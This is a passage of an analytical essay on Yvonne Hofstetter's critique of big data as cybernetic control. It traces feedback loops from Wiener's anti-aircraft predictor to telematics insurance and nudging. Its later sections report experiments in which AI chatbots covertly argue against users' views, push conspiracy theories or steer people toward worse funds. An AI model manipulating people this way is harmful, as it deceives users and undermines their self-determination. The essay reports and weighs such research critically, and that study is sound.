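# Yvonne Hofstetter's critique of big data as cybernetic control

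## Who Yvonne Hofstetter is and what cybernetics means

Yvonne Hofstetter, born in 1966, is a German lawyer, author and software entrepreneur who became known in the 2010s as a critic of big data. She uses the term for a chain of sensors, AI analysis and automated control, not just large datasets. She argues that companies now apply this chain to people to steer them, which turns persons with rights into objects of management and endangers democracy. The theory behind such a chain is cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

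### A critic from inside the trade

Hofstetter came to the subject as a practitioner. She studied law and worked for a while as a hotel manager before moving into technology, the journalist Jens-Christian Rabe wrote in *Eine stille Revolution*, an October 2016 portrait for the Süddeutsche Zeitung. From 1999 she worked for firms that built multi-agent systems, in which many semi-independent programs tackle a problem together. Those firms served the arms industry and automated trading, according to the Pirate Security Conference's speaker profile, *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2026). In 2009 she founded Teramark Technologies near Munich. Its software gave users a continuously updated view of financial market risks, according to *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2024), a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy. Rabe also mentions government clients.

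So she sold systems closely related to the ones she wrote against, and she was open about it. A short profile by the German broadcaster DW, *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2014), introduced her as a "self-declared artificial intelligence evangelist" who used no social media and wanted new laws on privacy and algorithms. Two years later she told Rabe that she did not want to be seen as an enemy of technology. She also said that she carried an old mobile phone that could only handle calls and text messages, and that she connected none of her household appliances to a network.

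The end of an essay she wrote for APuZ (2015), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, shows most clearly how the two halves fit together. She tells a story, true by her account except for the man's name, about a head of software development who quit an American company and built a business in which algorithms monitor, maintain and steer industrial plants. She concludes that nobody has to monitor and steer people to make money from AI, and that anyone who still wants to must protect them extensively. Her objection, then, is to automated control of people rather than of factories. The distinction may be less clear than she suggests, since factories have workers in them and financial markets consist of people's decisions.

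Her first book, *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything", 2014), has a subtitle about intelligent machines invading our lives. Her second, *Das Ende der Demokratie* ("The End of Democracy"), came out in 2016 and in paperback in 2018. She dedicated it to the European Parliament, and told Rabe that its lurid title was the publisher's idea. *Der unsichtbare Krieg* ("The Invisible War") followed in 2019.

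Quoting that second book requires care because much of it is fiction. A researcher named Scott builds an artificial politician named Ai and trains it inside a simulated society to find out whether machine intelligence and democracy are compatible. In a prologue set in 2101, an old woman remembers life under the machine. Hofstetter explains in a preliminary note that long stretches of the narrative are fictional, but that all the characters, including Ai, are figures from real life. She presents some of the most striking sentences about steering whole societies as Scott's thoughts.

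Since 2019 she has moved further into defence. She co-founded 21strategies in 2020 and has run it ever since, according to Rise of AI's *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter*, an undated conference profile. The company sells AI for tactical and strategic decisions under uncertainty to military and commercial customers. The German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt bought a minority stake. In a statement on the deal, which appears in Defense Advancement's *HENSOLDT and 21strategies Collaborate on Next-Generation AI for Defense Systems*, Hofstetter said her team had worked for military research laboratories before. She has also been professor of digitization and society at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences since 2020, according to The Org's directory entry *Yvonne Hofstetter*.

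21strategies has also led GhostPlay, a project with Hensoldt, the Bundeswehr University Hamburg and a Swiss consultancy, with money from the German Defence Ministry. GhostPlay is a virtual battlefield where procurement officials can test new features of drones or counter-drone guns and find weak points while the weapon is still a design. Cybernetics itself began with work on guns that had to hit evasive flying targets.

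### Wiener's predictor

In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their peak, Wiener wrote from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered his services. He took up the problem of timing anti-aircraft fire. A shell needed up to 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's present position would miss. Aiming ahead along a straight line would also fail if the pilot swerved.

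In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian of science Peter Galison explains how Wiener's "anti-aircraft predictor" dealt with this. Radar followed the plane, and a primitive computer drew up a statistical description of its movements over the last several tens of seconds. The computer then used that description to calculate where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Each run began with no data, so the machine modelled the habits of one pilot on one flight. Wiener found that data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another.

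Nobody on the ground could question the pilot or even see him, so Wiener treated man and aircraft as a single self-correcting machine. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the calculation was the same whether the cause was the pilot's handling, a design fault or a gusting wind. Wiener then analysed the Allied gunner the same way, including his reaction time and the delay before the gun turned. Galison strongly emphasises this step, in which Wiener used a description he had devised for an inaccessible enemy to describe people on his own side. Wiener soon extended it to human beings in general.

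The predictor failed as a weapon because it never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, and a shell could take 20 seconds to arrive. But the officials cleared to see it found even those few seconds uncanny, and Wiener drew a very large conclusion from this small success. In January 1943 he, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science* that presented feedback as a new category for the study of behaviour. Von Herrmann, in *Einführung*, counts the paper among the main foundations of cybernetics. Wiener and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal. Galison illustrates this with a person who crosses a room towards a narrow door, making small corrections on the way. For Wiener, the person's intention consists of those corrections, and there is no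 further mental state behind them.

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that a definition like this rules out nothing. It would allow a purpose to be found in a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, or a roulette wheel with a lump of lead on its rim. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the roulette wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from guided missiles and predictors, which actively correct themselves. Taylor's objection seriously weakens the definition of purpose but not the engineering, since a feedback device works whether or not it is called purposeful. Wiener and his colleague also insisted that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines, and this separate claim is the one that conflicts with Hofstetter's view of the person.

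Wiener chose the name "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, when he wanted one word for his group's work. He took it from *kybernetes*, the Greek for steersman. A steersman checks the heading against the course, moves the rudder and checks again. Wiener's book *Cybernetics or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* came out in 1948 and, to his surprise, sold very well. In 1950 he published a second book, for lay readers, about the social consequences of cybernetics.

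Anthropologists such as Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead applied the idea of feedback to the study of society. In the United States the movement faded fairly quickly, by Galison's account, while the Soviet Union first rejected cybernetics and then promoted it almost to the status of a state philosophy. In *Automaten*, the sociologist Rudolf Stichweh looked for cybernetics in an international encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences from 2001. He found no article on it or on Wiener in 16,695 pages. The one article on "sociocybernetics" dealt only with second-order cybernetics, a later branch that counts the observer as part of the system. If cybernetics has come back, as Hofstetter's argument implies, it is mostly no longer called cybernetics.

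### The thermostat and two German words for control

The usual example of feedback is a thermostat. Somebody sets it to 20 degrees. A sensor measures 17, the device compares the two numbers, and because the room is too cold it switches the heating on. The sensor goes on measuring. At 20 degrees the heating goes off; if someone then opens a window, the temperature drops and the heating comes on again. Engineers write the comparison as *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the target, *y* the measured value and *e* the error that the system tries to bring to zero. A simple thermostat needs little more than the sign of *e*. (Real ones allow a small margin around the target, or they would click on and off all day.)

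Such a device works without any information about why the room got cold, just as Wiener didn't need to know why the plane rocked. A person chose the target of 20 degrees, and the loop would work just as reliably with 15 or 30.

German engineers have two words for "control". *Steuerung* means acting on a system without checking the result. For example, a boiler on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning shuts down at eight even if an open window has kept the room cold. *Regelung* means measuring the result and correcting for it, as a thermostat does. Wiener's German publisher chose *Regelung* to translate the "control" in his title.

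A system has a feedback loop only if it measures the effect of its own last action and uses that measurement to decide the next one, however much else it measures. A boiler with an outdoor sensor that makes it burn more gas on frosty mornings is still an example of *Steuerung*, because the sensor measures the temperature outside and not in the room. Even if it sent a value every millisecond, the people inside might still be freezing.

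### Cybernetics in Hofstetter's books

The word "cybernetics" appears most prominently in the title of a chapter in *Das Ende der Demokratie*, "Kybernetik, die Wissenschaft von der Manipulation" ("Cybernetics, the science of manipulation"). The chapter is six pages long in the paperback. The next chapter is about "nudgers", described in its title as the political technologists of the 21st century. Nudging means changing how options are presented so that people are more likely to choose a particular one.

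"Manipulation" is a much harsher word than any in Wiener's title. Control engineers call whatever a controller turns up or down a "manipulated variable", but they don't imply deceit. The charge of manipulation fits only when the thing being regulated is a person who has not knowingly agreed to it. Hofstetter had been using the word for some time. Gapski (2015), in *Big Data und Medienbildung*, quotes a passage from *Sie wissen alles* in which she lists "analysis, prediction and manipulation" as the technologies of big data. He reads her as expecting them to spread to consumers next.

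Her other chapter titles use different German verbs for control. One is about whether an AI can *steuern* digital society, another about what one can *lenken* (the everyday word for steering a car) in a democracy, and a third about how AI can *regeln* society. Deutsche Telekom's *Vita* describes the book in English as being about algorithms that "control and regulate society", which looks like an attempt to preserve the pair *steuern* and *regeln*. But Hofstetter does not keep the engineers' distinction between them throughout, and *regeln* also has the everyday meaning of sorting something out. The old woman in the prologue plays on both meanings when she recalls that the machine recorded, predicted and decided for the best, and so everything in her homeland was always *geregelt*, both regulated and taken care of.

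One passage shows how the distinction could support her argument, although she does not draw it there. In a chapter that follows Scott's thoughts, American research planes fly into a hurricane and drop sensors near its eye. Forecasters work out the storm's path, and people on the coast board up their houses or leave. The data steer the citizens' behaviour but do not change the weather, and Hofstetter grants that this is for the citizens' own good. In engineering terms it is *Steuerung*, because the sensors measure the storm and not the people. The chapter then turns to smartphones, which it presents as measuring instruments that also make phone calls. Because these sensors measure people, whoever sends out a warning or an advertisement could in principle see who responded and adjust the next one. Scott's idea for his experiment goes in this direction: if big data can capture and manipulate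 the behaviour of millions, why not *regeln* a whole society the same way?

Hofstetter and eight co-authors signed the Digital Manifesto of 2015, later reprinted as Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) in the essay collection *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*. The manifesto credits Wiener with the insight that suitable feedback can control the behaviour of systems. It says that some researchers dreamed early on of steering the economy and society by these principles but long lacked the technology, and it names Singapore as today's model of a data-controlled society. Because the text is joint, the passage is not evidence of Hofstetter's own wording.

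The history is sound as far as it goes, and the Soviet episode supports it, but it does not show that today's technology companies got their ideas from Wiener. Galison offers a looser connection, in which the war left thousands of engineers who had worked with feedback systems, and the idea of feedback became part of their common language. On that account, a programmer can build a feedback loop around a customer without having heard of cybernetics.

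Worries about cybernetics are nearly as old as the science itself. The French friar Dominique Dubarle was writing about a governing machine as early as 1948. Anna-Verena Nosthoff's *Kybernetik und Kritik* (2026), a study of critiques of cybernetics, discusses him in a section whose title pairs that machine with "automated manipulation". The book covers eight decades of theory (Institute of Network Cultures, 2026). Among Hofstetter's German contemporaries, the philosopher Richard David Precht has attacked cybernetics for supposedly treating human beings like laboratory animals that respond to pleasure and displeasure, according to the online journal Vordenker.

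Elsewhere Hofstetter makes the argument without using the word "cybernetics". Her guest column for a Protestant academy in Bavaria, *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch* (Hofstetter, 2017), traces big data back to military air surveillance. Her example is the AWACS radar plane, which monitors the sky and identifies aircraft as civilian or military. By her account, the machine's control strategy will also automatically determine whether to leave an enemy fighter alone or force it away. She sums up the sequence as "monitor, analyse, steer". She writes that the data now come from people instead of objects in the air.

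## How data collection becomes a control loop

In her 2017 column, Hofstetter calls systems that "monitor, analyse, steer" the basic technology of everything autonomous, from networked factories to self-driving cars. Elsewhere she adds "replace", and writes that big data businesses openly do all four to their users. Her examples include wristbands that give instructions for a longer life and currency-trading programs that replace expensive human traders. She thinks people go along with this because it is comfortable to let somebody else decide.

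None of these verbs covers measuring the effect of the steering, the step that closes a feedback loop. Hofstetter's main example, the AWACS radar plane, can include that step, although she does not mention it.

### From the radar plane to the phone

The plane's sensors collect raw data on whatever is in the air. A single reading is rarely enough to identify an object, since an airliner and a fighter can fly at the same speed. The software therefore combines speed with radar cross-section (roughly, how large the object looks to radar) and civil flight plans. A large echo on a filed route is probably an airliner, while a small, fast one that matches no flight plan may well be military. Hofstetter calls this step data fusion and says armed forces have used such systems for twenty years.

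The next step is to decide how to respond. Whether an aircraft is civil or military is a matter of fact, but whether to force it away depends on the air force's goals and the risks it accepts. Somebody has to build those goals into the machine's control strategy, and Hofstetter doesn't specify who. Somebody also has to send interceptors, because software can't physically force a jet away. The sequence becomes a loop because the radar keeps tracking the intruder, and the interceptors can try something else if it hasn't turned round.

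Hofstetter says the move from aircraft to people began with the iPhone. In *Das Ende der Demokratie*, she retells Steve Jobs's January 2007 presentation, then lists the phone's camera, microphone, accelerometer, and light and position sensors, along with later software that locates the owner inside buildings. The readings go to the technology companies' computers. Owners also reveal their intentions when they search or send a message. She compares phone owners to T-shirts whose transmitters send signals from the shop shelf, the fitting room, the till and the washing machine.

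In the column, Hofstetter describes a counterpart to data fusion. She considers Gmail, YouTube and Google Fit especially critical because they come from one company, which can combine data on a person's mail, viewing habits and exercise.

The comparison with AWACS works well for monitoring and analysis, but less well for steering. An air force can compel a pilot to leave, and the pilot knows what the air force wants. A phone company can put something on a screen, change a price or withhold a service, but then it has to wait to see what the phone's owner does. The owner may not know that the company wants anything in particular.

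### A car-insurance example

Hofstetter's column lists the *Telematiktarif* among the fashionable means of total surveillance. Under this type of car-insurance policy, the insurer records how customers drive and can adjust their premiums. She does not explain how such a policy works. The following example is not hers, and its numbers are invented.

An insurer wants its customers to speed on no more than 10% of their trips. One driver speeds on 30%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Each month an app shows the driver a new price based on the gap. If each new price leads the driver to close a share *k* of the remaining gap, the gap after *n* months is 20 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ percentage points. The table compares a driver who closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month with one who closes a fiftieth.

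| Months | Gap if *k* = 1/5 | Gap if *k* = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 18.8 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 15.7 |

If *k* is a fifth, the gap halves in about three months, but if it is a fiftieth, halving takes almost three years. The phone, the target, the price list and the quality of the insurer's data are the same in both cases. Only the strength of the driver's reaction to the price differs. If *k* is zero, the insurer still has an excellent record of the driving, but the driving doesn't change.

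A control loop around a person needs a sensor, a target, a means of influence and a person who responds. Big data mostly improves the sensor. It can also help a company choose a better means of influence, but only if the person would react to some message or price.

*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2023) describes telematics car insurance as a kind of feedback loop, because it gives drivers information about their behaviour in order to change it. In the policy studied, an app gave every trip a score from 0 to 100, a weighted average of four sub-scores, and the insurer chose the weights. One sub-score fell with time spent driving at night or in the rush hour, so a nurse on night shifts would lose points because of her working hours. The insurer therefore decided what counted as "good driving", whereas an aircraft is civil or military regardless of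 how anyone scores it.

A driver can also reach the target without driving more safely. Quintero and Benenson (2020), in *Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View*, interviewed customers with such policies and analysed 186 enquiries from a German insurer's web forum. They found that the insurance can provoke dangerous driving. One possible explanation is that a driver who loses points for braking hard has a reason to carry on through an amber light.

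The drivers whom Cevolini and colleagues followed mostly ignored the app. Among 498 new customers tracked over 35 weeks, the median time spent in the app was 12 seconds a week. Even by a lenient statistical test, only 30 of the 212 customers with enough data for a trend clearly improved, while 42 got worse. Among the drivers who started out worst, 12 improved and three declined, but some of that may be chance, since people who begin with an unusually bad week tend to look better afterwards whatever the app shows them.

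This policy paid no reward for good scores, so it had only a weak way to influence behaviour. Money seems to matter a good deal. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, a 2024 randomised trial among an American car insurer's customers, reported that neither weekly feedback alone nor a delayed payment alone changed how much people handled their phones at the wheel. The two together cut phone handling by 15%, and doubling the payment did not increase the effect.

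In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) found a larger response in an American insurer's voluntary programme, where drivers became 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. Safer drivers were also more likely to join, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to get people to join at all. The improvement may not outlast the monitoring. Cevolini and colleagues describe a 2011 field experiment in which young drivers sped somewhat less when they could earn a discount, then sped more again once the discount ended. Heating controlled by a thermostat is similar, because the room cools when the heating is switched off.

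People also respond differently to the same incentive. Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, offered 86 drivers in Greece vouchers worth two and later five euros for good scores. Average drivers cut their speeding from 4.8% to 3.7%. If the target is no speeding, that closes a little under a quarter of the gap, though the study gives no reason to expect another quarter every month. Drivers in the riskiest group still sped, but by a smaller margin, and the most cautious drivers did not change. The study compared the same people before and during the offer, so other changes over the winter could account for part of the effect.

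None of this refutes Hofstetter. A 15% reduction is worth having for an insurer with millions of customers, and it would also be worth having for a company with worse aims. But a list of sensors doesn't show how strong the loop is. That requires measuring what people do in response.

### How much of the loop her evidence establishes

Hofstetter's evidence for the sensor part of the control loop is strong. Anyone can check that a smartphone contains the devices she lists and that its owner carries it nearly everywhere.

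Her case for the target is weaker. In the opening chapter of *Das Ende der Demokratie*, she says the technology companies have two goals, predicting their users' behaviour and steering consumers worldwide. But "steering consumers" isn't a specific target like 20 degrees or 10% of trips. A shop might want more purchases and a video service more viewing hours, and loops built around those targets would push people towards different behaviour.

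Hofstetter identifies the means of influence as features that make a platform hard to leave. Users who quit Facebook can hardly take their circle of friends to another provider. She also plays on the American expression "to hook", which can mean to connect, to catch a fish or to make somebody addicted. These are good reasons to expect people to stay on a platform, where companies can keep measuring them and sending them messages. But in the column and the book's opening chapters, she offers little evidence that the messages change what people do. She mentions the long queues outside Apple's shops, but people may queue simply because they like the product.

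The column gives one precise figure about pressure on individuals. Hofstetter writes that people in the United States who take out health insurance without having a Facebook profile or comparable online presence pay a 15% higher premium. If true, this would be strong evidence, because people could no longer escape the sensor by staying offline. She gives no source for the figure, although she footnotes other claims.

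American law makes the claim very hard to believe. Under the Affordable Care Act's rating rule, in *Title 42*, of the U.S. Code, premiums for individuals and small groups may vary only with the following:

- whether the plan covers one person or a family
- the area
- age, by at most three to one for adults
- tobacco use, by at most one and a half to one

The rule forbids variation by "any other factor", and a missing Facebook profile is another factor. It took effect for plan years from January 2014. (Four of the column's five footnotes cite material from 2014, so parts of the text may be older than 2017, but that doesn't rescue the sentence.)

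The rule does not cover every kind of health insurance, and generally leaves out large employers' plans, for example. But Axios, in *Why health insurers are paying to access personal data* (2018), wrote that employers' plans may not discriminate by health either, and that there was almost no market in which insurers could use personal data to raise people's rates. It expected short-term plans, which may turn high-risk customers away, to be the exception. So a surcharge of this kind might have existed in a small part of the market, but the claim is wrong as a statement about anyone who wants American health insurance.

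The fear behind it had more substance. ProPublica's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You* (2018) reported on insurers' interest in "lifestyle" data from outside the medical record, and patient advocates warned that companies could raise rates based on false information. As in the car-insurance example, the health insurers could collect the data and had a motive to use it, but here the law blocked the price signal. Hofstetter, a lawyer who calls for legal protection, could have cited this in support of her argument.

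### Warnings, forecasts and control

The hurricane case in *Das Ende der Demokratie* is a useful test because the steering in it is harmless. The goal is to keep coastal residents safe, and the means of influence is a broadcast warning, to which people respond. The only part of a control loop missing is a sensor that measures the residents as well as the storm.

The authorities could easily complete the loop by counting cars on the roads out of town, noticing that few people have left one district, and sending it a second, more urgent warning. This would be a feedback loop around human beings with all four parts in place, and most residents would probably be grateful for it. A control loop around people is therefore not wrong in itself, so Hofstetter's objection has to rest on something more.

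A likely candidate is whether people can judge the steering for themselves. The forecasters announce what they want and why. Residents can compare the forecast with others, check the weather themselves, and decide to stay. Suppose the authorities instead used phone data to work out which message would persuade each resident to leave, and showed invented wave heights to the stubborn ones. The target would be the same and more people might leave, but residents could no longer weigh the real reasons. Even a compulsory evacuation, which takes away more choice than a warning does, is more open than this because everybody knows who ordered it, and voters and courts can hold that person to account.

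Telematics insurance falls in between, because customers agree to it and can see their scores but may not know how the insurer weighs a late-night drive against a sharp turn.

The hurricane example also shows that prediction and control are different. Forecasters can predict a storm's path very well but can't move the storm, while a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without predicting anything. The chapter tends to conflate the two. It moves quickly from the idea that companies can foresee behaviour to the idea that they can shape it, and remarks that people who could predict the future have always been among the powerful.

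According to the chapter, researchers see many parallels between natural phenomena and societies, and have begun to analyse society much as they analyse hurricanes. An important difference is that a forecast can change what people do but not what a storm does. If forecasters predict a thousand deaths and everybody leaves in time because of the warning, the prediction turns out to be false.

An accurate prediction about people can likewise be weak evidence of influence. A company that correctly predicts that a customer will buy coffee on Monday may have steered the customer, or it may just have noticed that the customer buys coffee every Monday. Telling the difference requires comparing people who received the company's message with similar people who didn't, as the trial on phone use while driving did.

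### Ai and the step from customers to society

*Das Ende der Demokratie* uses fiction to extend the idea of control from customers to whole societies. The narration points out that consumers are also citizens with rights, and calls the worldwide steering of people undemocratic because it comes from above. The fictional scientist Scott applies the same technique to politics in an experiment that trains the artificial politician Ai inside a simulated society.

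Ai's tasks closely resemble those of the radar plane. Ai is meant to collect data, turn them into a picture of the situation, calculate forecasts and make decisions. Scott's purpose is benevolent. He wants Ai to save Europe from a "political accident" and to strengthen free societies against anti-democratic forces. He hopes it will find a path that preserves democracy, the rule of law and respect for each person's plans. He also expects that some of its proposals could be absurd, such as an artificial predator that would hunt down harmful apps and algorithms.

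Scott means well, so the thought experiment also covers problems that can arise without a bad ruler. The first is setting a target. An insurer can count speeding trips, but there is no agreed measure of democracy, and one of the book's later chapters is titled "How many variables does democracy have?" Even a good set of variables would not be enough, because voters are entitled to change their society's goals. A controller with a fixed target would register a lawful vote for different goals as an error and try to correct it.

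Another difficulty is that simulated citizens respond as their programmers specified or as the model learned, so Ai's success with them is only as informative as the model is accurate. The machine in the prologue does not distinguish simulated people from real ones, and begins to dispose of its followers like used laboratory animals.

Hofstetter is more restrained in her own voice than in her plot. In her preliminary note, she grants that artificial intelligence can help people to understand a complex life and master it more easily. She considers speculation about machines that outgrow humanity less pressing than the question of what happens to free societies once people who hold power over others gain control of networked AI. In her chapter on digitisation, she goes further and claims that everything is measured, stored, analysed and forecast so that it can then be steered and optimised.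 That claim concerns the purpose of collecting data and does not go as far as saying that a machine already regulates society.

Steering many customers is also different from steering a society. Thousands of companies run their own loops, and their targets conflict. A car insurer wants a courier to slow down, while a delivery platform may want the same courier to hurry. Nobody has set a target for the whole, and the result could be very different from what any of the companies intended. Hofstetter's best reply is in the column, where she argues that a few internet giants know the details of people's lives, while no democratically controlled state does. The fewer companies there are, the more their loops resemble Scott's experiment, except that voters have no say in the targets.

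## Prediction, nudging and the loss of self-determination

Voters have no say in a supermarket's sales targets either, and nobody fears for democracy because of that. Hofstetter has to show that a data company does something a supermarket doesn't. Her answer is that it acts on the decision itself, so that people carry out somebody else's choice and believe it is their own. Helbing and colleagues make most of this argument in the Digital Manifesto, which she co-signed, and Hofstetter supplies the moral basis in her 2017 column. Neither text numbers the steps, but in order they are:

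1. Personal data make people's behaviour predictable.
2. Whoever can predict behaviour can shift it towards a chosen goal.
3. People take the resulting decisions for their own.
4. Decisions that come about this way are not self-determined.
5. Democracy needs self-determined citizens.

If all five steps are true, steering people with their data damages democracy even when they like the result. The amount of damage depends mostly on the second step, because a company that shifts one decision in a thousand leaves the other 999 unchanged. The nine signatories concede that manipulative technologies have so far worked only partly. They think citizens have put up little resistance because freedom is disappearing slowly.

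### Predictable people

The first premise is the least controversial. Hesse (2020), in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*, describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski derived personality profiles from what people had "liked" on Facebook. Hesse notes that it is disputed whether such profiles decided the 2016 American election. The profiles could be accurate even if they did not affect the result.

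Helbing and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the more others know about us, the less likely free decisions with an open outcome become. That doesn't follow, because a friend who knows a vegetarian well can predict that she won't order the steak without making her any less free. If he keeps the prediction to himself, it doesn't affect her choice.

Something does change if he shows the card to the waiter, who then brings her a shorter menu. In the chapter that follows Scott's thoughts, Hofstetter mentions insurers and credit assessors who trust algorithmic profiles over professional experience. A bank that refuses a loan because it predicts a default takes away a choice from the applicant without changing their mind. This complaint about prediction is serious, and it doesn't depend on the second, third or fourth premise.

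### How far hidden influence moves people

Researchers have now tested something close to the second premise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is a shift of 1 percentage point compared with 21.

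This counts against premise 2, with two qualifications. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, so the small effect may reflect rare exposure more than resistance to persuasion (though a real covert persuader would face the same limit). It also argued against what people already believed. Helbing and colleagues expect manipulation to go unnoticed only when the suggestions suit the individual, and reinforcing people's existing leanings might work better.

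*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports four experiments on open persuasion, with 18,978 text conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations to a children's charity. When people were asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

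The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

That is awkward for a critique of big data, because volume requires no personal data. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailoring AI messages to the recipient made them much more persuasive than one generic message. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises earlier work by Hackenburg's group in which personalisation had a small effect compared with the choice of model or rhetorical strategy. A company with detailed data on voters may therefore be little more persuasive than one that sends everybody the same good argument. It could still use the data to decide whom to approach and when.

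Influence need not involve arguments, however. In a field experiment that Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025, software reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer posts with antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility shifted the users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The users had agreed to take part, but reordering feeds is closer to what Hofstetter fears than debate is, since platforms reorder posts anyway.

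The evidence for Hofstetter's claim about consumers is stronger than the evidence for her claim about citizens. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. People probably have weaker convictions about index funds than about taxes, and a company needs to influence them only at the moment of purchase.

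Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has found evidence of such strong effects outside experiments. The manifesto's signatories themselves say that it is hard to prove votes were nudged. A defender could use this to explain the lack of evidence, but it also makes the claim hard to refute and doesn't count as evidence for it.

### Nudges, ordinary and big

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular, start from the observation that people often choose badly out of habit or because of errors in their thinking. A canteen can nudge people towards fruit by putting it at eye level and the cake further back, without forbidding the cake. Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019) point out in *We have to Coordinate the Flow* that Thaler and Sunstein want to preserve or even enlarge freedom of choice, yet also use the word "steering".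 Their defenders can add that the canteen has to put something at eye level, so some influence is unavoidable.

Estimates of how well nudges work differ by a factor of ten. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that year, corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments, and put it at 0.04. DellaVigna and Linos, also in 2022, avoided this bias by collecting all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", published or not. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a sample of trials from academic journals.

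Some nudges may still work well, since effects can vary widely around an average. But 1.4 points is far from the power that some people, according to Helbing and colleagues, see in big nudging, which combines nudging with big data. They see it as a "digital sceptre" that would let a ruler govern like a wise king, without involving citizens in democratic procedures.

Big data would let nudges respond to feedback and would make them private. Nosthoff and Maschewski observe that ordinary nudging does not directly rely on feedback. A canteen that puts fruit first and leaves it there is practising *Steuerung* (control without feedback). If it recorded what each guest took and rearranged the counter for that guest's next visit, it would be practising *Regelung* (control with feedback), and it could drop whatever didn't work on that guest. Everyone in the queue can see the fruit and complain about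 it, but they can't see an arrangement made for one person's screen.

This is the best reply to Thaler and Sunstein. As with the hurricane warnings, it matters whether people can see that they are being steered and can object, and keeping their options open doesn't by itself ensure that. Helbing and colleagues go further and cite Kant's view that a state which tries to determine its citizens' happiness is a despot. That view would also condemn the fruit example, which seems excessive.

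### Whose decision is it?

According to the manifesto, personalised suggestions often fit so well that the resulting decisions feel like our own although they are somebody else's. Some evidence supports this third premise. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Participants steered towards the theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and came away with more trust in AI. They evidently didn't feel tricked. Later corrections reversed the effect, so the new belief was not especially deep.

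But everybody's decisions have outside causes. A woman may vote as she does because of her grandmother, and still call the vote her own. A more useful test is whether she would stand by the decision once she knew how it came about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes near to such a test. Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent weakened its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated two points or more on each. Part of the chatbot's effect thus depended on people not having its purpose in mind. (A warning beforehand may also simply put people on their guard, which isn't quite the same as regretting a decision afterwards.)

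Disclosure does not always help. In the index-fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues told some people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale, but the disclosure did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

Other people know that somebody else is deciding for them, and like it. Hofstetter's column describes the comfort of this, and the manifesto opens with Kant's 1784 definition of enlightenment as the exit from "self-incurred" immaturity, the inability to use one's understanding without another's guidance. "Self-incurred" fits a man who lets his wristband set his bedtime, but not somebody whom a company has deceived. The man doesn't mistake the wristband's decision for his own, so premise 3 is false of him, and whether he remains self-determined depends on whether he could still take the decision back. In the prologue to Hofstetter's *Das Ende der Demokratie*, the machine's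 followers can no longer do this because their feelings and values have withered.

### Persons and raw material

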